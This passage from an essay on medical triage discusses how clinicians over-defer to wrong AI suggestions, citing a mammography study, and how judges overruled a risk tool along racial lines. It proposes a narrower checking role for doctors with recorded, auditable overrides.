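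Experience only partly protects people from following wrong AI suggestions. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, the least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time and the most experienced 82%. When it was wrong, those figures fell to about 20% and 46%. A triage officer would have less time than a radiologist, and couldn't later find out whether a patient who had died without a ventilator would have survived with one.

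People can also introduce bias by overruling a fair recommendation. The economist Alex Albright found that judges in Kentucky were more likely to reject a risk tool's lenient recommendation when the defendant was Black than when a similar defendant was white. So if doctors may overrule a triage ranking for any reason, they can bring back the prejudices the ranking was meant to exclude.

These findings don't justify removing the doctor. Clinicians in these experiments deferred too much when they judged a whole case with the system's answer in front of them. They might do better with a narrower job, such as checking, before they see the score, whether the data fit the patient and whether a stable disability has added points. Section 5c similarly required two specialists to examine patients independently before agreeing. A doctor who still disagrees with the ranking could overrule it by recording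 a medical reason about short-term survival, and inspectors could then compare these overrides across groups.
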